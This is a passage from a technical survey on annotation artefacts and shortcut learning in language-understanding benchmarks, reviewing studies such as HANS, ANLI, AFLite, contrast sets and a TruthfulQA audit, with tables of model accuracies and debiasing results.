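| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
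| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so if these nine combinations are the entire dataset, a model given only one side cannot do better than chance. A model given both sides can memorise the table and label every example correctly. The label depends on a combination, as it does in the reviews with "wasn't" and "delicious". A partial-input test cannot show whether a combination that determines the label reflects meaning or an arbitrary code.

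Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1 percent. When they added only the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6 percent. The gain equals 15 percent of the first model's errors.

In one of these items, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly chose contradiction, and the most similar training examples included captions of children smiling at a camera. The researchers call this an artefact because the extra word seems useless to a human reader. That is debatable, since people tend to smile for photographs, although "camera" does not prove that the boy isn't crying.

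*JustLogic* (2025) is a newer and clearer case. It tests whether models can decide if a statement is true, false or uncertain given a set of premises. A partial-input baseline, trained on the statements alone, scored 63.2 percent. This revealed a problem but underestimated it, because a simple rule based on word overlap scored 71.8 percent.

Models trained on complete items may use the rest of the input even when a partial-input model scores highly. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare a model to a person learning a task from examples that happen to allow cheating. The person has to cheat if part of each example is missing, but may learn the task properly from complete examples.

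To test this, they rewrote the premises of 300 SNLI items so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. They chose items that had been easy for simple models, because these were most likely to contain cues. One hypothesis was that a girl rides her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks an ox through a green field, and in the new one she rides it through the Sahara, so a contradiction becomes an entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before.

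A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data averaged 73 percent accuracy on the edited items, compared with 91 percent on the normal test set, so it must have used the premise for many of them. But its accuracy was only 42 percent on items that the edit changed from neutral to entailed, so the study's title is too strong.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, used a cruder edit that a program can make. They replaced each premise with one from a random other item, which should make the pair neutral. Twelve models fine-tuned on MNLI still kept their original answer of "entailment" or "contradiction" in 18 to 53 percent of cases.

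Models fine-tuned on SQuAD2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, almost always detected a similar swap, although a partial-input baseline did well on that dataset too. The baseline's score therefore did not predict how much the full models relied on one part of the input. The swap is an easy test, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Two random texts share few words, so a model that judged entailment only by word overlap could score almost perfectly on it.

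## How models take up artefacts, and whether large language models still use them

Showing that a model relies on an artefact requires separate evidence that the data contain a cue, that a model can use it, and that this particular model does use it. Word counts are enough to show that a cue exists, and a partial-input baseline is enough to show that a model can use it.

To find out whether a model uses a cue, researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer changes. Elazar and colleagues point out that deleting the premise is not a clean test, since a model trained on pairs may behave oddly just because its training data contained no such inputs.

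### A cue in the data and a cue in use

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI relied on ten cues in its data. A language model proposed the cues as short programs, such as one that checks for a negation in the hypothesis, and the researchers kept only those that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrote items to remove a cue without changing how the premise and hypothesis were related. If a classifier had relied on the cue, the probability it gave to the associated label should fall after the rewrite.

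BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Three cues for contradiction affected BERT but had no measurable effect on RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high with this pattern. So even a strong correlation in the data may have no influence on a model.

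In a check of 100 rewritten items, 94 still had the correct label. Rewriting a sentence inevitably changes more than the cue, and if an item contained several cues, the rewrite removed them all at once. The measured effects are therefore upper limits on each cue's influence.

### Why training favours the easy rule

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss, a measure of error that is highest for confident wrong answers. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two equally common labels and that a shortcut gives the right one for 99 percent of the training examples. A model that guesses has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A model that uses only the shortcut, with 99 percent confidence, has an average loss of

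−(0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01) = 0.056

When the shortcut fails on 1 percent of the examples, it removes 92 percent of the loss, so learning the intended skill can remove at most another 8 percent. If the shortcut fails on 10 percent, the remaining loss is 0.325, or 47 percent of the original. Nearly all the pressure to learn the skill comes from the examples where the shortcut fails, because only there do the shortcut and the skill give different answers.

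A feature's influence also depends on how easy it is to learn, and spotting "not" in a hypothesis is much easier than comparing two sentences. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which image models sometimes relied on a simple feature even when a more complex one predicted the label better. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a similar result, that a feature's influence depends on how easily the model can extract it after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide.

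In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that a small neural network learns the easy feature first. Each input is a long list of 1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third number, which is the easy feature, matches the label in all but a small share of examples.

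The network first learns to use the third number, whose influence grows exponentially. Once the network is confident about the examples that fit the shortcut, they contribute little to further learning, and the correct rule remains suppressed. If counterexamples become rare enough as the lists get longer, accuracy approaches 100 percent on examples that fit the shortcut and 0 percent on the counterexamples. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

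The researchers also found preliminary evidence that when counterexamples remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that spurious features have a similar early advantage in a different simplified setting. Neither proof covers a full language model, but experiments on inference data are consistent with both.

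### Word overlap and the HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models were judging entailment by word overlap. They counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that supported this rule and only 261 that contradicted it. The 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those by treating this pattern as a sign of contradiction.

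The researchers built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. It has 30,000 items made from templates. Each rule gives the right answer for half of the items that test it and the wrong answer for the rest. The table shows an example of each rule failing, along with BERT's accuracy after training on MNLI.

| Rule: a premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT, entailed items (%) | BERT, other items (%) |
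|---|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

BERT scored 84 percent on MNLI's test data, but on HANS it answered "entailment" almost every time. It gave that answer for every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", although the swap changes the meaning. Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, averaging 76 percent accuracy, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed items, so their mistakes do not fit the overlap rule.

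BERT could learn the exceptions. After McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to its training data, it scored about 100 percent on all six parts of HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT did well on some of the missing types and failed completely on others, so part of the improvement was specific to the templates.

### The few examples that break the rule

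Later models did better on HANS without any added examples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, reported an overall accuracy of 77.1 percent for the large version of RoBERTa. A version of BERT with no pretraining scored 49.9 percent, about what guessing would give.

Pretraining evidently helped the models learn from a few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, but it could not replace them. To test whether the models needed these counterexamples, the researchers removed MNLI training examples that had high word overlap but were not entailed, starting with the highest overlap. By their count, 727 such examples had complete overlap. With 6.4 percent removed, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect.

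Models also learn from counterexamples late in training. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when the ordinary test score levels off may therefore produce a model that relies more on the shortcut than it would with further training.

Models need more examples to learn some exceptions than others. The Quora data contain 247 non-paraphrases in which both questions use exactly the same words, yet none of the models Tu and colleagues trained on Quora scored above 43 percent on PAWS. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, accuracy quickly reached 100 percent on HANS but only about 90 percent on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex.

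### Arguments and the word "not"

Another early test used a dataset of short arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, and the model must choose the assumption that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the alternative is that they all do.

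Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that BERT's best run scored 77 percent, close to the 80 percent average for people without training. But the word "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64 percent of items, and in 61 percent of those items, that assumption was the correct one. A program that chose it and guessed on the remaining items would score about 57 percent:

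0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.57

BERT must also have used cues other than "not", which pointed to the correct assumption only 52 percent of the time in the test data. Given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, BERT still reached 71 percent in its best run.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. In one copy, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each assumption is now correct once and incorrect once, so no word in it predicts the answer. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50 percent on this version, with a best score of 53 percent.

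The researchers concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The evidence supports this for BERT trained on this dataset, which has only 1,210 training items, but does not show what the model could have learned from better data.

*NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (Benjamin Heinzerling, The Gradient, 2019) compared such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's unintended cues. Heinzerling proposed routinely testing datasets by removing parts of the input, shuffling it or replacing its content words. If a model's score barely changes, the dataset probably contains cues that let the model answer without the missing information.

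### Removing words from the benchmarks

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis applied tests of this kind to eight large language models, which were prompted without training on the task, and to fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa. They ran four of the language models themselves and used the other four, the "hosted" models, through a cloud service. A program identified each word's class, then removed every word of one class from both texts. Without nouns, for example, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a". Earlier work had found that people often could not label such items.

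To compare systems with different starting scores, the researchers calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one retained:

R = 100 × (score after removal − chance) / (original score − chance)

R is the percentage of a system's above-chance accuracy that remains after the data are altered, so 100 means that the system lost nothing and 0 means that it fell to chance. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 87.8 to 72.8 percent when nouns were removed. Chance is 33.3 percent with three labels, so R = 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72 percent.

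Removing words can also make a language model favour one answer. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96 percent of MNLI items without nouns, up from 63 percent. Where answer scores were available, the researchers corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score across all items before picking the highest. For example, the correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retention on MNLI from 22 to 49 percent.

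The table compares MNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models.

| System | MNLI accuracy, original (%) | MNLI retained without nouns (%) | ANLI accuracy, original (%) | ANLI retained without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
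| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answered directly retained 36 to 72 percent on MNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Model size made little difference, since the larger and smaller OLMo models had similar retention on MNLI. The contrast therefore seems to come mainly from the datasets.

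This does not prove that MNLI's cues are responsible, because ANLI may depend more on nouns. When the researchers removed verbs instead, the systems that answered directly retained 50 to 81 percent on MNLI and 47 to 66 percent on ANLI, a much smaller difference.

Solved examples in the prompt could also encourage a model to use shortcuts. Elazar and colleagues found that GPT-3 became less sensitive to changes in part of the input as it was given more examples, even though its test accuracy improved. In the newer study, five solved examples changed the OLMo models' retention on MNLI by no more than two points. The two studies used different models and measures, so the effect of examples remains uncertain.

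### Shortcuts or memorised items

A language model might also do well on damaged MNLI items because it saw the originals in pretraining. To check for this contamination, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first searched an earlier version of OLMo's published pretraining data for 13-word sequences from each benchmark. They found matches for the premises of 21 percent of MNLI items and more than 70 percent of items in ANLI's first two rounds. Memorisation therefore cannot easily explain why the models retained more of their performance on MNLI than on ANLI.

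The models also lost about as much accuracy on items whose premises appeared in the data as on other items. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference, and those differences went in both directions. But the search could detect only exact copies and covered the training data of only one model family.

To test for shortcuts, the researchers used a simple hypothesis-only classifier to identify MNLI's "easy" test items, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If models use cues in the hypothesis, they should lose less accuracy on easy items when part of the input is removed, as long as the cues remain. Qwen and both OLMo models did. OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on easy items than on the others when nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed.

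The effect reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, with all three models losing 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items. This edit removes function words such as "no" and "not", which are among MNLI's strongest cues, so items that were easy because of a negation are no longer easy. But it also removes adjectives, and restoring those raised overall retention on MNLI nearly as much as restoring adverbs, so the reversal cannot be attributed to function words alone.

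The best evidence comes from 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. The premises came mostly from Wikipedia pages created after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote most of the hypotheses, following MNLI's original instructions for some and avoiding its known cues for others. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only items whose labels agreed. This left 168 items in MNLI's style, 148 without its known cues, and 52 pairs from different versions of the same Wikipedia article.

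With the nouns removed, all eight models did better on the new MNLI-style items than on the new items without cues. They retained 50 to 75 percent on the MNLI-style items and 37 to 57 percent on the others, with a gap that ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 25 for Qwen. This fits the explanation that the models relied on cues in MNLI. If they had relied on memorisation, they should have done badly on both kinds of item.

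When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed again. The seven models tested this way retained 42 to 59 percent on the MNLI-style items and 62 to 74 percent on the items without cues. Memorisation cannot explain either result, because the items were new.

Most items in the comparison had only one volunteer's label, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the hypotheses without cues were longer. These weaknesses might affect how much a model's performance drops when words are removed, but they do not readily explain why the order reversed.

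### Answers the model already knows

A model can also answer correctly without part of the input because it learned the relevant fact in training. This differs from memorising test items, since the fact may have come from an unrelated source. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suspect that this is why models did well on BioASQ's biomedical questions even without the evidence passages. Models retained much less on MNLI without the premises, between 26 and 51 percent of their above-chance performance.

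Removing function words had a different effect here too. Models retained 83 to 96 percent of their performance on BioASQ with only nouns and verbs left in the passages, but 38 to 47 percent on MNLI with only the nouns and verbs of both texts. On BioASQ questions that ask for a specific fact, models retained similar shares of their performance on older questions and on ones from after their training data ended. That would be surprising if the models had merely memorised the questions.

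Prior knowledge can also lead a model to give a true answer that the text does not support. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three current models short texts about people with the names of 995 public figures. The models had to label each person's occupation, age group and country using only the text, and to answer "cannot determine" if the text gave no evidence.

When a text contradicted what was known about a famous person, none of the models answered from prior knowledge. When the text provided no evidence, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still never did, but GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the famous person's occupation 17 percent of the time. It did not do this for invented names. For example, it labelled Sheryl Crow an entertainer when the text said only that she liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden.

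Luna gave 359 unsupported answers about famous names, and 354 of them were true of the famous person, so checking the answers against an encyclopaedia would have missed the problem. Luna stopped giving these answers when the prompt included a sentence saying that the person might only share a famous person's name, so the model was able to follow the text.

### Exceptions, and what a high score leaves open

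The evidence for shortcuts on MNLI itself is weaker for the hosted models. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items than on the others when the nouns were missing, whereas the shortcut account predicts a smaller loss on easy items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed that smaller loss only when the premise was missing, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference. Among the other models, Muse Glimmer showed the smaller loss only when the researchers removed verbs or shuffled the words.

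Among the new items written in MNLI's style, all the hosted models lost less on the easy ones, so they can use such cues. It is unclear why they showed so little sign of this on MNLI itself. They may have relied on cues that the simple classifier could not detect, such as word overlap, or they may have memorised some of MNLI. The researchers also tested them on smaller samples, which made differences harder to detect.

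Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, also departed from the main pattern. Without nouns, it retained 38 percent on ANLI and 43 percent on MNLI, whereas for most other systems the MNLI figure was at least twice the ANLI one. These results come from one model tested on 400 items per task, and they are not corrected for any tendency to favour one answer. On the new items it behaved more like the others, retaining 50 percent on those in MNLI's style and 42 percent on those without cues. It is therefore too early to say that reasoning prevents a model from using shortcuts.

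Models that use cues may not need them. With no words removed, all eight models scored 93 to 98 percent on the new items that avoided MNLI's known cues. These items were fairly easy, because the researchers had dropped any that the volunteers labelled differently from the intended answer. But the scores are strong evidence that the models can draw ordinary inferences from a premise.

A high score on MNLI is weaker evidence of that ability, because a model can get many items right by following cues instead. The model may still have the ability, even though the benchmark does not test for it. A better test needs items on which the cues and the correct inference lead to different answers, as in the non-entailed half of HANS.

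## What cleaning the data or changing the training can repair

Researchers have tried to repair datasets by deleting, adding or rewriting items, and to train models so that they rely less on whatever cues remain. A repaired training set should produce a model that does better on data collected elsewhere, while a repaired test should give scores that follow the intended skill more closely. Lower scores on a repaired test are not enough to show that it measures the skill better, because mislabelled or obscure items would lower them too.

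### Deleting the telltale items

The simplest repair is to delete items in which a cue reveals the label, but Gururangan and colleagues warned that this can create a new artefact. In the MNLI pairs that Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues counted, 407 of the 461 uses of "no" were in contradictions. Deleting those contradictions leaves 54 uses, all in entailed or neutral hypotheses. A model could then learn that "no" rules out contradiction. This rule is just as artificial as the old one, that "no" signals contradiction, and it has no exceptions in the data. Gururangan and colleagues preferred to balance such words across the labels.

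Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, tried deletion on a large scale. They searched SNLI's hypotheses for words and short phrases that usually appear with one label, such as "video games", which appears with the contradiction label 85 percent of the time. In one experiment, they removed every training item containing a phrase that had the same label more than 70 percent of the time, then trained ESIM, an inference model older than BERT, on the remaining 44 percent of the data. Here, test items are "easy" if all such phrases in them point to the correct label and "hard" if they all point to a wrong one.

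| Training data | All test items (%) | Easy items (%) | Hard items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 87.6 | 97.6 | 68.2 |
| Random 44 percent | 85.9 | 97.2 | 64.2 |
| Filtered 44 percent | 83.8 | 88.2 | 68.8 |

The gap between easy and hard items shrank from 29 to 19 points, but almost entirely because the model did worse on the easy ones. Training on the filtered data led to better results on hard items than training on a random sample of the same size, but hardly better than training on the full data.

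### Filtering with a classifier

Deleting phrases only works for cues that someone has thought to look for. AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, removes any item that a simple classifier finds too predictable. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a model such as RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
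2. Split these items at random many times. Each time, train a linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other part.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the items with the highest scores, then repeat from step 2 until few items score above a chosen threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Filtering reduced the SNLI training data from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy was 92.6 percent on the original data and 62.6 percent on the filtered data. Randomly cutting the data to the same size lowered its accuracy by only about 4 points. Hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 72.0 to 48.5 percent, still well above chance.

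Filtering also produced better training data for some purposes. RoBERTa scored 94, 46 and 39 percent on the three kinds of non-entailed HANS items after training on a more lightly filtered set of 182,000 pairs, and 88, 28 and 22 percent after training on all of SNLI. These scores leave out the entailed half of HANS, so a model that answered "entailment" less often would also score higher. On most of the other inference tests, the difference was small.

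The main objection to filtering is that an item can be predictable because the inference is obvious. Human accuracy fell from 88.1 to 77.8 percent on the filtered data, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples. The human figures come from SNLI's original annotators, so those annotators must have disagreed more about the items that survived. Items with wrong or debatable labels are hard to predict, which may help them survive the filter.

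### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe filtering as an arms race. The first models tested on HellaSwag, whose makers had filtered out easy items, scored 47 percent, and later models reached 93 percent. Scores on WinoGrande, a pronoun test filtered with AFLite, rose from 79 to 90 percent. Dataset makers then filter the next dataset with a stronger model, which can detect subtler regularities. If this filtering were taken to the extreme, only items whose labels no model could predict would remain.

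Perfect balance would leave nothing to learn. Suppose each item is a pair of digits, labelled 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Across the items 00, 01, 10 and 11, neither digit predicts the label by itself, but the pair determines it. If every pair also had to occur equally often with both labels, there would be no rule left. The same happens in a text dataset when the balancing covers word combinations as long as the longest text.

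Long before that point, balancing would also remove the default assumptions that Schwartz and Stanovsky consider part of understanding. For example, in 2022, when they wrote, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, although that answer would be wrong for 2019 or for the television series *The West Wing*.

This argument is stronger for training data than for tests. A test of whether a model uses the context needs items in which the default answer is wrong, even if such items are rare in ordinary language. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations, but object to the aim of removing them all.

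### Writing items against a live model

Another approach is to have people write items that a current model gets wrong, as Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) did to build ANLI in *Adversarial NLI*. Each worker received a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to fit. A model labelled the hypothesis immediately, and if the model was right, the worker could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model mislabelled a hypothesis, at least two other people checked the target label. The test set contains only checked items that the model got wrong.

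In one item, the passage is a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the story, but the model chose "neutral".

The three rounds used progressively stronger models. The first used BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI, and the later ones used groups of RoBERTa models also trained on data from the previous rounds. The share of attempts that produced a confirmed error fell from 18 percent in the first round to about 8 percent in the second and 9 percent in the third, which had more varied passages.

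ANLI was useful as training data. RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER scored 32.8 percent on ANLI's test set, about chance. Adding ANLI's training items raised the score to 53.7 percent and left the model's accuracy on SNLI and MNLI almost unchanged.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that building a test from the items a model gets wrong can leave out skills that the task requires but the model already has. The resulting test no longer represents the task, and it can favour models that are merely different from the one used to select the items.

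Suppose an old model and a new one each get 900 of 1,000 ordinary items right, but make their 100 mistakes on different items. On a test made up of the old model's mistakes, the old model scores 0 percent and the new one 100 percent, although they are equally accurate on the task. BERT scores 0 on ANLI's first round because the round consists of items BERT got wrong. Bowman and Dahl would keep such tests as a supplement to ordinary ones, and would put more effort into collecting and checking representative items.

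### Editing items to change the label

Editing items can break the link between a cue and a label without deleting anything. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people revise the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct. When only the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears with two labels, so its wording cannot predict the label. A hypothesis-only model scored 69 percent on SNLI, but 44 percent after retraining on the original and revised items together.

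The table shows how models that read both texts did on original and revised test items.

| Training data | Original items (%) | Revised items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 55.4 |
| 8,300 original and revised pairs | 73.5 | 67.1 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 64.3 |

Training on the small mixed set gave better results on the revised items than training on a set of original pairs sixty times its size. But the same kind of editing produced both the training and test revisions, so the model may partly have learned the editors' habits. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues cite a study by Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) in which models trained on this augmented SNLI data generalised no better than models trained without it.

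Contrast sets apply this idea to test data. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made small edits to test items and recorded the correct label for each new version. For example, inserting "never" into "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" would change the answer from yes to no. A model that relied on a cue elsewhere in the item would tend to give both versions the same answer.

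The analysis in *Competency Problems* favours edits that change the label only half the time. If an edit is equally likely to keep or change the label, whatever words it involves, both labels are equally likely afterwards and no word predicts either. If every edit changes the label, editors may turn a positive review into a negative one by replacing "amazing" with "awful", so "awful" still predicts a negative label.

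The contrast sets fit this analysis. In the edited BoolQ questions, where a typical word coincided with a changed label 43 percent of the time, almost no word still predicted the answer. In film reviews, where every edit changed the label, the words were about as predictive as before. The proof assumes that edits to different words are independent, which is unrealistic for language, so Gardner and colleagues offer the result as a guideline.

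Another objection is that small edits produce only a narrow range of examples. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger changes to film reviews. Training on the changed reviews improved sentiment classification, in some settings by more than training on people's edits did.

### Discounting a shortcut during training

Researchers can also leave the data alone and change how the model learns from them. In a product of experts, as Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, describe it, the first step is to train a bias-only model on the suspected cue, for example by giving it only the hypotheses. The main model then trains in combination with it:

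combined probability ∝ main model's probability × bias-only model's probability

The products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model to make the combined prediction correct, and the main model is then tested or used on its own.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The untrained main model gives each label 1/3, so the combined probabilities are also 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's combined probability, and training raises that label's score in proportion to 1 minus that probability.

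| Correct label | Loss, main model alone | Loss, combined | Push, main model alone | Push, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1.10 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Entailment | 1.10 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.9 |

The main model therefore learns little from items whose labels the cue already predicts, and much more from the exceptions. On the entailed item, the combined prediction favours entailment over contradiction only if the main model rates entailment more than eight times as likely.

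The mathematical justification assumes that the cue and the rest of the item carry independent information once the label is known. This is doubtful for a word such as "not", whose effect on the label depends on what it negates and on the premise. The method also requires someone to identify the cue in advance.

*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids the second problem by replacing the bias-only model with a weak general one, assuming it will learn the shortcuts by itself. But a weak model will also learn any easy but real inferences, and the main model then gets less training signal for them.

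Weighting the training items has a similar purpose. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, gave each item a weight of 1 divided by the probability of its label given the hypothesis, much as they had done with question counts on Quora. In the example above, a contradiction would get a weight of 1.25 and an entailment a weight of 10. They smoothed the weights because a small error in a low probability changes the weight a lot.

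Training DIIN on MNLI this way raised its accuracy on JOCI, a judged dataset in which MNLI's cues are misleading, from 41.2 to 48.6 percent. Its accuracy on MNLI itself fell from 76.2 to 66.7 percent. Some loss is expected when a model stops using cues that work on the test. But accuracy also fell on MNLI's hard items, from 66.2 to 62.2 percent, so the weighting apparently made the model worse at some ordinary inferences too.

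### Six surface features in TruthfulQA

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) applied filtering to finished tests, using only cues that a person can inspect. They examined the revised TruthfulQA, which has 790 pairs of one true and one false answer. They withheld the questions from a simple classifier and gave it six features of each answer: whether it begins with a negation, how many negation words it contains, how often it uses hedges such as "probably", its length, its average word length, and how varied its vocabulary is.

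It labelled 68.9 percent of the answers correctly. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random true answer above a random false one, was 0.715, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the signal came from negation. "No" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC was 0.592.

The researchers ran the same audit on other datasets, using only the hypotheses for inference data and only the questions for BoolQ.

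| Dataset | AUC from the six features |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| MNLI | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 0.591 |
| FEVER | 0.578 |
| ANLI | 0.559 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 |

HaluEval QA tests whether a model can distinguish correct answers from "hallucinated" ones made up by a language model. The correct answers average 2.3 words and the false ones 11.2, so length alone is almost enough to identify the label. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same fault because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA with their original labels. On those items, the six features predict the label with an AUC of 0.971, without using the question or the source passage.

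### Pruning the pairs

The researchers' repair method, Audit-Prune, deletes the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. Each pair gets a score:

score = sum of (classifier's weight for a feature × size of the pair's gap on that feature)

The sum includes only features on which the pair's gap has the same direction as the dataset's average gap. Suppose true answers in the dataset are on average longer and contain more negations, and the weights are 0.6 for negation and 0.1 for length. If the true answer in one pair has more negations by two standard deviations but is shorter than the false one, length adds nothing and the score is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the false answer has more negations, negation adds nothing to the score. Such pairs tend to stay in the dataset and help cancel the pattern.

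The program deletes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier, recalculates the scores, and repeats until the AUC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then goes through the deleted pairs and restores any that don't push the AUC above the limit. With a limit of 0.53, it kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had deleted and restored. On the 476 pairs, the classifier's accuracy was 52.2 percent and its AUC was 0.528.

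Recalculating the scores was essential, because scoring all the pairs once and deleting them in that order never brought the AUC below 0.583. Using AFLite to cut the data to the same size, 476 pairs, left an AUC of 0.603, because AFLite removes whatever its classifiers can easily predict rather than targeting these six cues.

### Less leakage and better measurement

Training on the pruned set helped when the cues were misleading. The researchers used nine language models to turn TruthfulQA's answers into numbers, and trained a simple classifier on each model's numbers to tell true answers from false ones. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of TruthfulQA's true answers. In one pair, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses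 accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

On average, the classifiers scored 49 percent after training on all 790 pairs, 43 percent after training on a random 476 and 59 percent after training on the pruned 476. The pruned set's improvement over the full set was statistically reliable for five of the nine classifiers. On another 131 pairs, whose answers a language model had written without regard to these features, the averages were 63, 61 and 61 percent respectively. Pruning therefore showed no sign of making the classifiers better at recognising truth in ordinary answers.

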